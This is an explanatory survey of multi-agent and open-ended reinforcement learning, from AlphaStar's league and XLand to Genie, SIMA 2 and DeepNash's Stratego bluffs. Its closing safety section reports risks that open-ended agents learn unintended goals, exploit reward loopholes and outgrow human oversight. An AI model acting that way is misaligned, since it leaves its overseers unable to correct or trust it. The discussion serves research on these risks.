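A population can supply teammates as well as opponents. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents together on a version of Quake III Arena in which two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. Players tagged by an opponent return to their starting point, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each match used a newly generated map. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and their game points, and teammates had no private communication channel.

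One win or loss after thousands of actions gives an agent little idea of which actions helped. Each agent therefore had its own internal reward, which assigned a value to events such as picking up or capturing a flag. Training ran at two levels:

- Within a match, reinforcement learning changed the agent's policy to collect more of its internal reward.
- Across matches, population-based training compared how often the agents won. It replaced weak agents with copies of stronger ones and made small random changes to the copies' internal rewards and learning settings.

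An agent that overvalued picking up flags, for instance, might earn plenty of internal reward and still lose its matches, and a copy of a more successful agent would then replace it. The system matched players of similar skill, so that the result was usually in doubt and both sides could learn from the match. Agents trained by self-play learned nothing when the final result was their only reward. When the researchers tuned the rewards by hand, the agents' performance levelled off below that of strong human players.

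The population did much better. In a tournament on maps new to everyone, pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per match than pairs of humans. Humans beat two agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams won 5% of the time. Two professional games testers, who could talk to each other freely, then looked for weaknesses in one fixed pair of agents. After twelve hours of practice, they won 25% of games and drew 6.3%.

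Faster reactions explain part of the agents' advantage over people. The agents responded to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, against 559 for people, and 80% of their tags hit, against 48% for people. People had better vision and aim at long range. When Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to a human level, the agents won less often, but still more often than people. In *Capture the Flag* (2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues later trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents.

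Forty people took part in the tournament, and in a survey they rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players, even though the agents had never trained with people. The survey is weaker evidence of cooperation than the win rates are of skill, since people may just have liked having a teammate who won. Still, the agents had learned to work with whoever was on their side. Midway through training they often followed a teammate around, but they stopped as they got better at dividing the work.

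### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II gives agents many more ways to cycle through strategies without improving. Each player chooses one of three races, builds an economy and commands hundreds of units, while most of the opponent's activity stays hidden. An agent has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. Agents also rarely discover new strategies by chance. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first builds aircraft, because it doesn't know how to use them, so ordinary trial and error steers it back to ground units.

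*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) described how AlphaStar overcame both obstacles. The agent first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, which was enough to place it above 84% of ranked human players. It then trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying too far from human play and rewards for following build orders taken from human games. The penalty and rewards kept a wide range of strategies in use.

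The opponents came from a league of twelve learning agents. The system regularly saved frozen copies of these agents, which stayed in the league as permanent opponents. Almost 900 players accumulated this way.

| Type of agent | Number | Trains against | Returns to the human-imitating policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main agent | 3 | current main agents (35% of games); all past players (50%); players it used to beat but no longer can, and past main exploiters (15%) | never |
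| Main exploiter | 3 | current main agents, or easier past versions if it keeps losing | after beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit |
| League exploiter | 6 | all past players | with 25% probability, after beating the whole league in over 70% of games, or after a time limit |

A main exploiter is trained to find a flaw in the main agents, so it doesn't need to be a good all-round player. A frozen copy of it stays in the league, so the main agents have to fix the flaw. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat.

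Fictitious play would choose past opponents with equal probability, wasting many games on players the agent always beats. AlphaStar instead uses prioritised fictitious self-play, which weights each opponent according to p, the agent's chance of beating it. One such weight is (1 − p)², and a higher exponent would concentrate training more on the hardest opponents. If the agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, so they get about 1%, 23% and 76% of the games. Struggling agents and main exploiters use p(1 − p) instead, which favours opponents of about their own strength.

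| Chance of winning | Equal weights | (1 − p)² | p(1 − p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 76% | 21% |

Under the (1 − p)² rule, an agent can't make up for consistently losing to one opponent by beating weak players more often. It has to learn to beat every opponent, including the rare one with an unusual strategy.

After 44 days of training, AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public servers. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the system as the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport with no restrictions on the game. An earlier version had won all ten of its games against two professionals in December 2018, but it had looser limits on its actions and could view the map without moving a camera. A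 prototype that had to move a camera then lost to one of those professionals.

In smaller experiments on a single map, main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Agents trained by plain self-play reached 1,519, close to the main agents' 1,540, but forgot more. Their win rate against the past version they did worst against averaged 46% over training, compared with 71% for the mixture of self-play and prioritised opponents. In the league itself, exploiters moved through specialised strategies, while main agents mostly just got stronger. The league contained about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved an exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone.

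The achievement had clear limits at the time:

- **Human data.** Without any human games, an agent in the small experiments rated 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent.
- **Interface.** AlphaStar received a list of visible units and their properties instead of pixels, including some details that people have to remember or infer. Vinyals and colleagues capped its rate of action and made it move a camera, and a professional player on the team judged the conditions fair.
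- **Compute.** Each of the twelve agents used 32 of Google's TPU chips, and 16,000 games ran at once for each agent.
- **Opponents.** It played on four maps under anonymous accounts, so no one could study it over many games. The Capture the Flag agents had faced that test for twelve hours. AlphaStar's ranking says little about how it would have fared.

### Autocurricula

In both projects, other agents created the problems that each agent trained on. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, a 2019 manifesto by Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, made this the basis of a broader theory of how intelligence develops. It begins with a player alone at a Go board who wants to surround as much territory as possible. The player can do this by lining the edge with stones, and then has nothing left to learn. If a second player also wants territory, the game becomes Go, which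 has occupied people for thousands of years.

AI researchers had been building ever more test worlds by hand, a bottleneck that the manifesto calls the "problem problem". An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that a group of learners generates by adapting to each other. When one player changes strategy, the other's old behaviour no longer works, so it has to explore and learn new skills even without a special incentive to do so.

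Such challenges come from cooperation between learners as well as competition, because solving a social dilemma tends to create a new one. If a fishing village punishes people who take too many fish, everyone benefits, but each villager would rather leave the punishing to others. If the village hires guards to do it, somebody has to watch the guards. Leibo and colleagues argue that institutions can grow more elaborate in this way as long as each solution leaves a new temptation to free-ride.

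They also expect autocurricula to stall under several conditions:

- In a game like rock-paper-scissors, the same challenges can come round forever, and new skills don't accumulate.
- If agents forget how to beat old strategies, those strategies can return and restart a cycle, even in a game with room for progress. Training against a large and varied set of past opponents helps prevent this.
- In a game with few strategies, learning is likely to settle at an equilibrium, and the supply of new problems runs out.

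Forgetting is sometimes harmless. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, rediscovered several standard human sequences of moves and later dropped some of them, presumably because it had found better ones.

The manifesto also suggests how humans avoid such cycles. People learn from each other accurately enough for inventions to outlive their inventors, and a large population is less likely to lose a skill when one expert dies. On this view, cultural memory plays the same role for people as a store of old opponents does for AlphaStar. The theory is suggestive, but the manifesto draws on examples from biology and earlier AI projects and reports no new experiments. It also leaves open whether autocurricula can produce enough variety to solve the "problem problem". XLand, a later DeepMind project, generated new games as well as new opponents.

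### Games shaped like spinning tops

To study how many opponents a population needs, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, asked what the games that people enjoy have in common. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of styles at that level that beat one another in cycles. Beginners who play to win can do so in many ways, each with its own weaknesses. At high skill levels there are fewer good styles, so skill decides most games. The bottom is also narrow, because few strategies lose to everyone.

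The middle of the top can be very wide. In Go, each player could start by placing stones on their own half of the board in an order that encodes an identifying number. Both players then look up the two numbers in an agreed table to see who should win, and the loser resigns. Since the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, it can describe a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. These strategies are legal, though nobody plays them, and Czarnecki and colleagues argue that learning algorithms are more exposed to such cycles than people are.

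Training against a large enough population avoids getting stuck in cycles. Suppose that strategies fall into layers, that every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and that the population contains a complete layer. A new agent that beats the whole population must then come from a higher layer. An agent from a lower layer would lose to the complete layer, and an agent from the same layer would already be in the population and couldn't beat itself. Real games don't divide so neatly into layers, but a similar result holds for groups of strategies that the researchers build from equilibria.

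To test the idea, they sampled about 1,000 players for each of several games, including Connect Four and small versions of Go. A simple algorithm kept replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest player that could beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but populations above a size that depended on the game nearly always reached the strongest player.

Some games don't have this shape. In the Disc game, an artificial game similar to rock-paper-scissors, no population was large enough to stop the cycles, while a single opponent was enough in a game decided by skill alone. In Blotto, players divide troops among several battlefields, and better play requires mixing more strategies, so the spinning top gets wider towards the point.

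The StarCraft evidence is weaker because it comes from AlphaStar's league, which has the predicted shape partly because of how it was built. Its earliest players lose to nearly everyone because later agents were trained to beat them, while they were not trained further in response. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the data describe the league better than StarCraft itself. The researchers also have no practical way to calculate in advance how large a population a large game requires.

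The account offers an explanation for why human data matters. An agent that starts by imitating good players begins higher on the spinning top, where it is narrower and a smaller population can cover the styles the agent will meet. However, the theory covers only two-player zero-sum games, so it can't be used to work out how many partners an agent needs in Harvest or Cleanup.

### Populations and language models

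Researchers have since applied these methods to language models. *SPIRAL* (2025) used the simplest version, self-play, to improve a model's reasoning by training it on zero-sum text games. One model played both sides, which can make training unstable because the same network is trained toward opposite goals.

Self-play has another weakness when a model writes its own exercises. In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) found that a single model soon settled on writing coding problems it could already solve. They replaced it with four teachers and four students, each a small set of added weights on the same underlying model. A teacher's reward rises as its student fails more often, but falls to zero if the student never succeeds, which discourages impossible problems. The system pairs teachers with students by AlphaStar's prioritised method and replaces weak members with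 altered copies of strong ones, as in Capture the Flag.

The students' success rate then fell whenever the teachers found harder problems and rose again as the students caught up. On LiveCodeBench, a test of recent programming-contest problems, the population averaged 27.0%, compared with 17.3% for the single model. On two easier coding tests, the gain was under two points. Each member received as much computing power as the single model, so the whole population used several times more.

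Language models can also write the opponents or partners. In *PopGen* (2026), a model turned descriptions of different behaviours into programs that served as training partners. In all four test environments, agents trained with these programs worked better with unfamiliar partners than agents whose training partners had learned from model-written rewards. *Melting Pot* had also tested how well agents worked with unfamiliar partners, using partners trained by DeepMind's researchers.

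*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper whose co-authors include Lanctot, replaces the slow reinforcement learning in step 3 of PSRO with a language model. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the programs in the current mixture, or a summary of them, and writes a new program to beat them. The researchers tested each method in 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 bots, mostly from old programming contests, and scored it by its average winnings minus its worst loss. The best version scored 122, while PSRO with neural networks scored −532. A language model that predicted the opponent's next throw did slightly better, at 126, but needed 1,000 calls per match.

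In repeated Leduc poker, the new method won an average of 49.3, compared with 39.8 for an equilibrium strategy, because it learned to exploit weak opponents. Its worst result was a loss of 4.4 to the equilibrium strategy. The programs are readable, so the researchers could see why they worked. One program estimates how often its opponent folds, and it bluffs with any hand against a player who always folds.

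*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) automates step 2 instead. It uses AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by repeatedly mutating and testing them, to search for better rules for choosing the mixture, with separate rules for training and evaluation.

Rock-paper-scissors and poker strategies probably appear in Gemini's training data, which may have made these games easier for it. Hennes and colleagues respond that the model still had to work out how to beat a particular new mixture of opponents. They leave open whether the method can handle StarCraft, where a description of the game and the opposing strategies might not fit into a prompt.

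## Open-ended learning and generated environments

An agent that trains against a population keeps meeting new opponents but always plays the same game. AlphaStar, for example, learned only StarCraft II. From 2021, DeepMind researchers also varied the rules and the landscape, so that agents would have to learn skills that carry over to unfamiliar games. The new challenges came mostly from software that generated a vast number of tasks and picked the ones that suited the agent's current ability, rather than from rivals, as in an autocurriculum.

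### XLand

DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team described XLand, a 3D environment for two or three players, in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke et al., 2021). The team included Max Jaderberg and Wojciech Czarnecki, who had worked on Capture the Flag.

Each XLand task combines a world, a game and a set of co-players. To make a world, the software fits tiles together into a landscape with ramps between levels, then scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs across it. A nine-by-nine grid of tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts. The game gives each player a goal, which combines simple conditions using "and", "or" and "not". In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the other, who tries to stay out of sight. Each player receives its own goal but not the others'. A task lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and a player earns one point for every step on which its goal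 is met.

Goals in this form let the researchers calculate how competitive a game is. They take the combinations of conditions in which at least one player scores, and calculate the share in which another player doesn't. Suppose one player has to hold a yellow sphere and the other has to stand near a yellow pyramid. There are four combinations: neither condition holds, only the first does, only the second does, or both do. At least one player scores in three of them, and only one player scores in two of those three, so the game's competitiveness is 2/3. Competitiveness is 0 when both players have the same goal, and 1 in hide and seek.

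Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. Before training on a task, the agent therefore played it ten times, as did a control program that acted at random. The system kept the task only if it passed three tests:

1. The agent seldom got a high score, so it still had something to learn.
2. The agent usually did better than the control program, so the task was within its reach.
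3. The control program did badly, so luck alone wasn't enough.

Population-based training, which was also used for Capture the Flag, adjusted the thresholds for each agent. As agents improved, their tasks began to include stronger co-players and more competitive games, though nobody had programmed that shift.

The team trained five generations of agents. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent from the previous one, and that agent also joined the pool of co-players. The first two generations earned points for achieving a goal and then for undoing it, which gave them a reason to keep moving objects. When the team removed task selection from a later generation, the score that agents reached in at least 90% of games fell by about 65%.

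The researchers tested the final agent on worlds and games it had not seen in training. It scored at least one point in 95% of the test tasks, and the rest were impossible even for people, such as making an unwilling opponent hold an object. One point out of 900 is a low threshold, but the agent also averaged 585 points on 42 hand-designed tasks, including versions of Capture the Flag and hide and seek.

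In one of these tasks, the agent had to reach an upper floor that had no ramp. It threw objects about until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. The Open-Ended Learning Team notes that the agent may have been looking for a ramp, or may just have learned to move things around when it was stuck. The agent failed at other tasks. It fell into chasms, which its training worlds never contained, and it couldn't build several ramps in a row. It also failed to lead a co-player that was following it to a particular floor, though it learned to do this after 30 minutes of extra training on an easier version of the task.

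XLand also produced some evidence about cooperation. The team built a version of the game Chicken and had 13 snapshots of the final agent, taken at different points in its training, play each other. Later snapshots cooperated more often with copies of themselves, but were more likely to dominate the earliest snapshots. The researchers suggest that cooperation requires two capable players.

### AdA and learning within minutes

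The XLand agent approached each new task with skills it already had. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) introduced AdA, an agent trained to work out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. The researchers extended XLand with rules that transform objects. Under one such rule, a yellow sphere and a black cube vanish when they come close together, and a purple cube and a new black cube appear. When the game hides these rules, the player has to experiment and may destroy an object it needs.

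AdA attempted each training task between one and six times in a row. The world reset after every attempt, but the agent's memory didn't, so the agent could earn more reward by using early attempts to gather information. After training, the researchers froze the network, so AdA could improve only through in-context learning, as the agents of Meulemans and colleagues later did in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

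AdA scored higher with more attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks. It improved about as fast as human players on 30 hand-designed tasks. Comparing their total scores is less reliable because the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. The players solved a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using one object to move another, which rarely came up in AdA's training.

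The team varied one part of the system at a time to find out what this ability depended on.

| Part | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curriculum | selected or random tasks | selection helped greatly |
| Network size | 6 to 265 million parameters in the main network | larger networks did better, especially on hard tasks and with more attempts |
| Memory | with or without attention, which lets a network look back at specific moments | networks without it failed to adapt |
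| Task pool | 200 million or 25 billion tasks | the larger pool was better, most of all for the larger network |
| Teacher | large network with or without early guidance from a smaller trained one | without guidance, the large network did worse than a small one |

The better of the two selection methods, prioritised level replay, looks for tasks with high regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. Nobody knows the best possible score for billions of tasks, so the method estimates regret from errors in the agent's predictions. It keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimates and replaces the lowest of these whenever a new random task has a higher estimate.

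AdA's results depended on scale and curriculum together. A bigger network gained more from a bigger task pool, but it needed a smaller teacher network to start training. The largest network wasn't always the best choice once the team accounted for the amount of computation it used.

The team trained a separate version of AdA on a mixture of solo tasks and two-player tasks with a shared goal. In one test, two copies had to pass objects over a wall, and after a few attempts they had divided the work. On tasks that one player could also solve alone, two copies did far better than one copy paired with a partner that moved at random. Because the players shared a goal, they didn't face a social dilemma. Pairing two copies of the same agent also differs from Melting Pot, which tests agents with unfamiliar partners.

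### A definition of open-endedness

The position paper *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended if an observer finds its outputs both novel and learnable. Feryal Behbahani and Edward Hughes, who led the AdA team, wrote it with Tim Rocktäschel and five other Google DeepMind colleagues.

Suppose that an observer has seen a system's outputs up to time t and tries to predict the output at a later time T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the size of the error and E its average over chance. The system is novel if, for every t and every T after it, some still later time T′ satisfies

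E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In other words, an observer who stops learning will always find something harder to predict further on. The system is learnable if, for all times t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

so that seeing more of the past always makes a given output easier to predict.

AlphaGo passes both tests when an expert Go player observes successive versions of the program during training. Later versions are novel because they play winning moves that experts would not expect, and AlphaGo is learnable because experts can improve their results against it by studying its play.

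A television showing random static is learnable but not novel. If every dot is equally likely to be black or white, a viewer can learn those odds and make better forecasts. The static isn't novel because the next hour is no harder to predict than the last, even though each dot remains random.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer and the time span. Someone who already knew the perfect strategy for Go would find nothing new in AlphaGo, and an average player would eventually become unable to learn from it. Hughes and colleagues count AdA as open-ended for only about a month of training, after which its new abilities began to level off because its tasks and network were too limited.

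A system can also pass both tests and have serious weaknesses. Researchers have found strategies, simple enough for amateurs to learn, that beat programs modelled on AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. AlphaStar's exploiters searched for such flaws, but the definition doesn't require a system to find them.

Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. A language model trained on a fixed dataset is not, because an observer who has learned the patterns in the data will no longer be surprised by what the model produces. They argue that such a model would have to choose new problems and test its ideas against evidence to make discoveries that its data doesn't contain. The argument is weaker against models that keep learning from their own actions, which is the kind of system they propose building. They suggest using language models to pick the problems, since these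 models have learned what people tend to find interesting.

### Genie and SIMA 2

XLand's designers still had to write its tiles, objects and rules by hand. A world model removes much of that work. It is a network that predicts how a scene will change in response to an action, so an agent can use it as a simulator. *Genie* (2024), whose authors included Hughes and Rocktäschel, introduced an 11-billion-parameter model that turns a text description, photograph or sketch into a world a user can control.

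Genie learned from internet videos that had no record of which buttons were pressed, so it had to infer a small set of actions from the changes between frames. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, explains that Genie identifies changes that are predictable and consistent enough to compress into a short code. One code might come to represent moving left without being labeled that way. A second part of the model predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and the chosen code.

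Google DeepMind (2024) identified a shortage of rich and varied training environments as the bottleneck for general agents when it announced Genie 2, and offered generated worlds as a "limitless curriculum". To be useful, these worlds had to stay consistent for long enough. Genie 2 could in theory run for up to a minute but often broke down much sooner, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds*. Genie 3 stays consistent for several minutes and lets users change the world by typing. Genie 4 followed on October 27, 2026, with sound and with Gemini models guiding the simulation. Objects and visual details can still drift over time, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*. An agent trained in such a world might learn from these errors.

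In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) developed an agent to act in such worlds. The agent is a Gemini model that watches the screen and operates a virtual keyboard and mouse. It learned mostly from recordings of people playing commercial video games, followed by reinforcement learning. Without this training, the underlying model succeeded only 3.2% of the time on the team's game tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and nearly as often as people. In Minecraft, which the team had left out of the training, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories.

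The team also placed SIMA 2 in realistic landscapes made by Genie 3, where the agent could find its way to landmarks. These were demonstrations without a measured success rate. The Decoder reported that Genie 3 has no information about the agent's goal and responds only to its actions. Something else therefore has to set tasks and judge the results.

In one experiment, a Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored video of the attempts from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts. The team first tried the scoring on a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never trained on. Over several rounds, SIMA 2's scores passed 50, the threshold for success, across the whole set, and sometimes exceeded those of human players. An agent trained this way learns whatever the scorer rewards, so the scorer's standards matter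 a great deal.

Little multi-agent learning remains in this work. XLand agents trained with up to two co-players whose goals could conflict with theirs, while AdA's partners always shared its goal. SIMA 2 mainly interacts with a person who gives it instructions, and Gemini sets its tasks, filling the role that opponents played for AlphaStar. When Genie 3 launched, DeepMind was still experimenting with ways for several agents to interact in one world, according to *DeepMind reveals Genie 3 “world model” that creates real-time interactive simulations*. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* advertises that users can add characters to a scene by typing. Such characters can make a world more varied, but they don't create a social dilemma unless they have their own interests and respond to the agent's actions.

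### Safety and human oversight

An open-ended system is hard to supervise because it keeps producing surprises, and Hughes and colleagues discuss the risks in their 2024 paper. Open-endedness makes some familiar problems worse, such as an agent learning a different goal from the one its designers intended or finding a loophole in its reward. Open-ended search explores aggressively, so it may lead an agent to try more dangerous actions, especially outside a simulation. It may also make discoveries that people can use to cause harm.

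Other risks come from the definition itself. Designers can try to correct an ordinary reinforcement learning agent by changing its reward, but an open-ended system often has no clear objective to change, and it is unpredictable by design. Its outputs may also become too complex for people to understand well enough to guide it. Hughes and colleagues also warn of effects on society, such as feedback loops like those behind sudden stock market crashes. Even systems that are safe separately may cause problems together. For example, two open-ended systems could stop each other from making progress.

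They reply that human oversight can be part of the process that drives discovery. People could choose which outputs the system builds on, much as human ratings already shape language models. The system would have to show them important and unexpected results, and explain those results well enough for people to keep learning. On this view safety and usefulness go together, because a system is no longer open-ended for people once they can't follow it.

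This reply gives developers a reason to want oversight, but it doesn't guarantee that they will keep it. A system that has lost its human observers could still be open-ended from its own point of view, so Hughes and colleagues say human observers must come first where safety is concerned. They also describe steering such a system without ending its open-endedness as an unsolved problem. The human role can be small, as in SIMA 2's self-improvement loop, where Gemini could both choose the tasks and judge the attempts. People's preferences entered the scoring through a small set of video comparisons that the team used to calibrate it.

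## Computing equilibria, from OpenSpiel to Stratego

A two-player zero-sum game has a definite solution, its Nash equilibrium, while an open-ended system does not. Finding the equilibrium is especially hard when players hide information from each other, and Tuyls's team at DeepMind worked on this problem for years.

### Hidden information and exploitability

When cards are hidden, the value of a move depends partly on what the player would have done with other cards. Suppose A and B each put one chip in a pot. A then draws a card that B can't see, which is equally likely to be strong or weak. A can fold or bet another chip, and B can answer a bet by folding or matching it. If B matches, A wins the pot with a strong card and loses it with a weak one.

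If A bets only with strong cards, B can fold every time, and A breaks even on average. If A always bets, B can always match, and A breaks even again. A does best by betting with every strong card and a third of its weak cards, which wins a third of a chip per hand on average whatever B does. B's equilibrium strategy is to match two bets in three. Bluffing is therefore part of A's equilibrium strategy, and a program can learn it without human examples.

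To solve such a game, researchers look for an equilibrium policy that covers every information state, which is everything a player knows at a given moment. They measure progress by exploitability, which for a set of policies π is averaged over all N players:

Expl(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ max Uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(π) ]

The maximum is over all policies π′ᵢ available to player i. If A never bluffs and B matches two bets in three, A can't gain by changing policy, but B could gain a third of a chip by folding to every bet. The exploitability is (0 + 1/3)/2, or 1/6 of a chip.

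An exact calculation has to go through the whole game, so it works only for small games. For this reason, *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* used only games with fewer than 350,000 information states. In larger games, researchers have to rely on results against actual opponents, who may not find a strategy's worst weakness.

### OpenSpiel

Progress was hard to compare while each group wrote its own games and algorithms. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019) introduced a free library of shared ones. The developers hoped it would become a standard benchmark for multi-agent learning, as a collection of Atari video games had for single agents. The first version had more than 20 games, including chess, Go, backgammon, small forms of poker, an auction and a negotiation game, and about two dozen algorithms and analysis tools, including policy-space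 response oracles and an exploitability calculator. The developers put simple code that other researchers could read and change ahead of maximum speed.

OpenSpiel has grown since then. Google DeepMind researchers drew 69 games from it for a 2026 study. People outside the company use it too. Gambit, a software project for computing equilibria, has a tutorial on training agents in OpenSpiel and comparing their strategies with exact solutions.

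Version 1.6.11 of OpenSpiel is dated January 5, 2026, in the project's *open_spiel* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Releases* describes that version as preparation for OpenSpiel 2.0 and credits the Kaggle Game Arena team with helping to improve the library's core. In Game Arena, AI models compete at chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. A library that DeepMind built to train specialised agents is thus now also used to test general-purpose models.

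### Why simple learning goes in circles

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins a point if the choices agree, and the mismatcher wins a point if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability 1/2.

A simple model of learning, the replicator dynamics, comes from evolutionary game theory. It makes an action more likely when the action does better than the player's current average:

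dπ(a)/dt = π(a) [ Q(a) − Σ_b π(b) Q(b) ]

Here Q(a) is the expected reward of action a against the opponent's current policy. If both players mostly show heads, the mismatcher moves towards tails. The matcher follows, the mismatcher goes back to heads, and the cycle repeats.

The players' strategies never converge to the equilibrium. Let x and y be the two players' probabilities of showing heads. Under the replicator dynamics, the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant. It is 0.0625 at the equilibrium and smaller everywhere else. Players who start at x = 0.9 and y = 0.5 have a product of 0.0225, so they circle the equilibrium forever without reaching it.

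In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020), Perolat, Munos and colleagues proved that a broad family of learning rules also cycles in games with many moves and hidden information, if the equilibrium gives every action some probability. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average behaviour over time does approach an equilibrium, and older methods use that average as their answer. But averaging is awkward with neural networks, because researchers have to store many old networks or train another one to approximate their average, which introduces errors.

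### Regularised Nash dynamics

Perolat and colleagues instead changed the game so that the current policy itself would converge. Their method, which DeepMind later called regularised Nash dynamics, compares each player's policy with a reference policy ρ and adjusts the reward:

rᵢ(π, a) = rᵢ(a) − η log[ πᵢ(aᵢ) / ρᵢ(aᵢ) ] + η log[ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ) / ρ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ) ]

The first new term lowers player i's reward for choosing an action more often than the reference does, and the second raises it when the opponent does so. The number η sets the strength of both. Suppose η is 0.2, a player shows heads 80% of the time, and the reference does so 50% of the time. The player loses about 0.09 points for each heads and gains about 0.18 for each tails, which pulls the policy back towards the reference. The opponent's reward changes by the opposite amount, so the game remains zero-sum.

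The method repeats three steps:

1. Change the rewards using the current reference policy.
2. Let both players learn in the changed game until their policies settle.
3. Make the settled policies the new reference.

The penalty works somewhat like friction. In step 2, it steadily pulls the players towards a single resting point, so they spiral inwards instead of circling. The penalty biases that point towards the reference, so it isn't yet an equilibrium of the original game. Step 3 gradually removes the bias, and the resting points converge to the original game's equilibrium.

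In a run of matching pennies with η = 0.2, this happens quickly, even though both players start with a reference policy of almost always showing heads.

| | Matcher shows heads | Mismatcher shows heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| After round 1 | 90% | 26% |
| After round 2 | 47% | 39% |
| After round 3 | 48% | 50% |

With a larger η, each round settles faster but ends closer to the reference, so the method may need more rounds. The proof covers two-player zero-sum games and a few related classes, such as networks in which each player plays zero-sum games against their neighbours.

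### DeepNash

Stratego was the method's largest test. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board and tries to capture the other's flag. When two pieces meet, both players see what they are, and the weaker one usually leaves the board. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues put the size of the game tree at 10⁵³⁵, compared with 10³⁶⁰ for Go and 10¹⁶⁴ for no-limit Texas hold'em.

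DeepNash, the Stratego agent, learned both the opening arrangement and the later moves by playing itself, without any human games. Its training applied regularised Nash dynamics to a deep neural network. The network took as input the board, the last 40 moves, and what each side's moves had revealed about its pieces. DeepNash chose each move directly from the network's output, without searching ahead or calculating which hidden pieces the opponent probably had.

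The network gave every legal move some probability, including blunders, and even rare blunders matter in a game with hundreds of moves. So the researchers trained the agent to drop very unlikely moves and added checks during play to catch obvious mistakes. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion and a co-author, helped find weaknesses in successive versions.

DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing Stratego programs. In April 2022 it played 50 ranked games against people on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego, and won 42, which put it third in both the 2022 and all-time rankings. The Gravon result shows that DeepNash played at an expert level against people in ordinary ranked matches, but not that it was close to unexploitable. Checking that would have required calculating a best response to it, which would have taken far too much computing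 power.

Perolat and colleagues describe several bluffs from these games:

- DeepNash chased an opponent's 8 with an unidentified scout, a piece worth only 2, as if it were the 10. The opponent tried to capture it with the spy and lost the spy.
- In another game, DeepNash moved its real 10 so that it looked like a weaker piece. The opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8.
- DeepNash passed up a chance to capture a 6 with its 9, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9.

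In a fourth game, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8, but it knew many of its opponent's strongest pieces and had revealed none of its own remaining ones. It estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and won. Its training rewarded only the game's result, with the penalty for straying from the reference, and never deception itself. It learned to bluff because predictable players lose, as in the small poker game.

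### Search and cheaper self-play

Another approach to hidden information is to search during play. *Student of Games* (2021), from researchers at Google DeepMind and the Czech company EquiLibre Technologies, introduced a single algorithm for games with and without hidden information. The algorithm combines self-play with a search that accounts for what each side may know. It played chess and Go strongly, and it beat the best openly available program at two-player no-limit hold'em and the leading program at Scotland Yard, in which detectives hunt a mostly hidden fugitive. The researchers proved that its play approaches perfection as computing power and network capacity grow.

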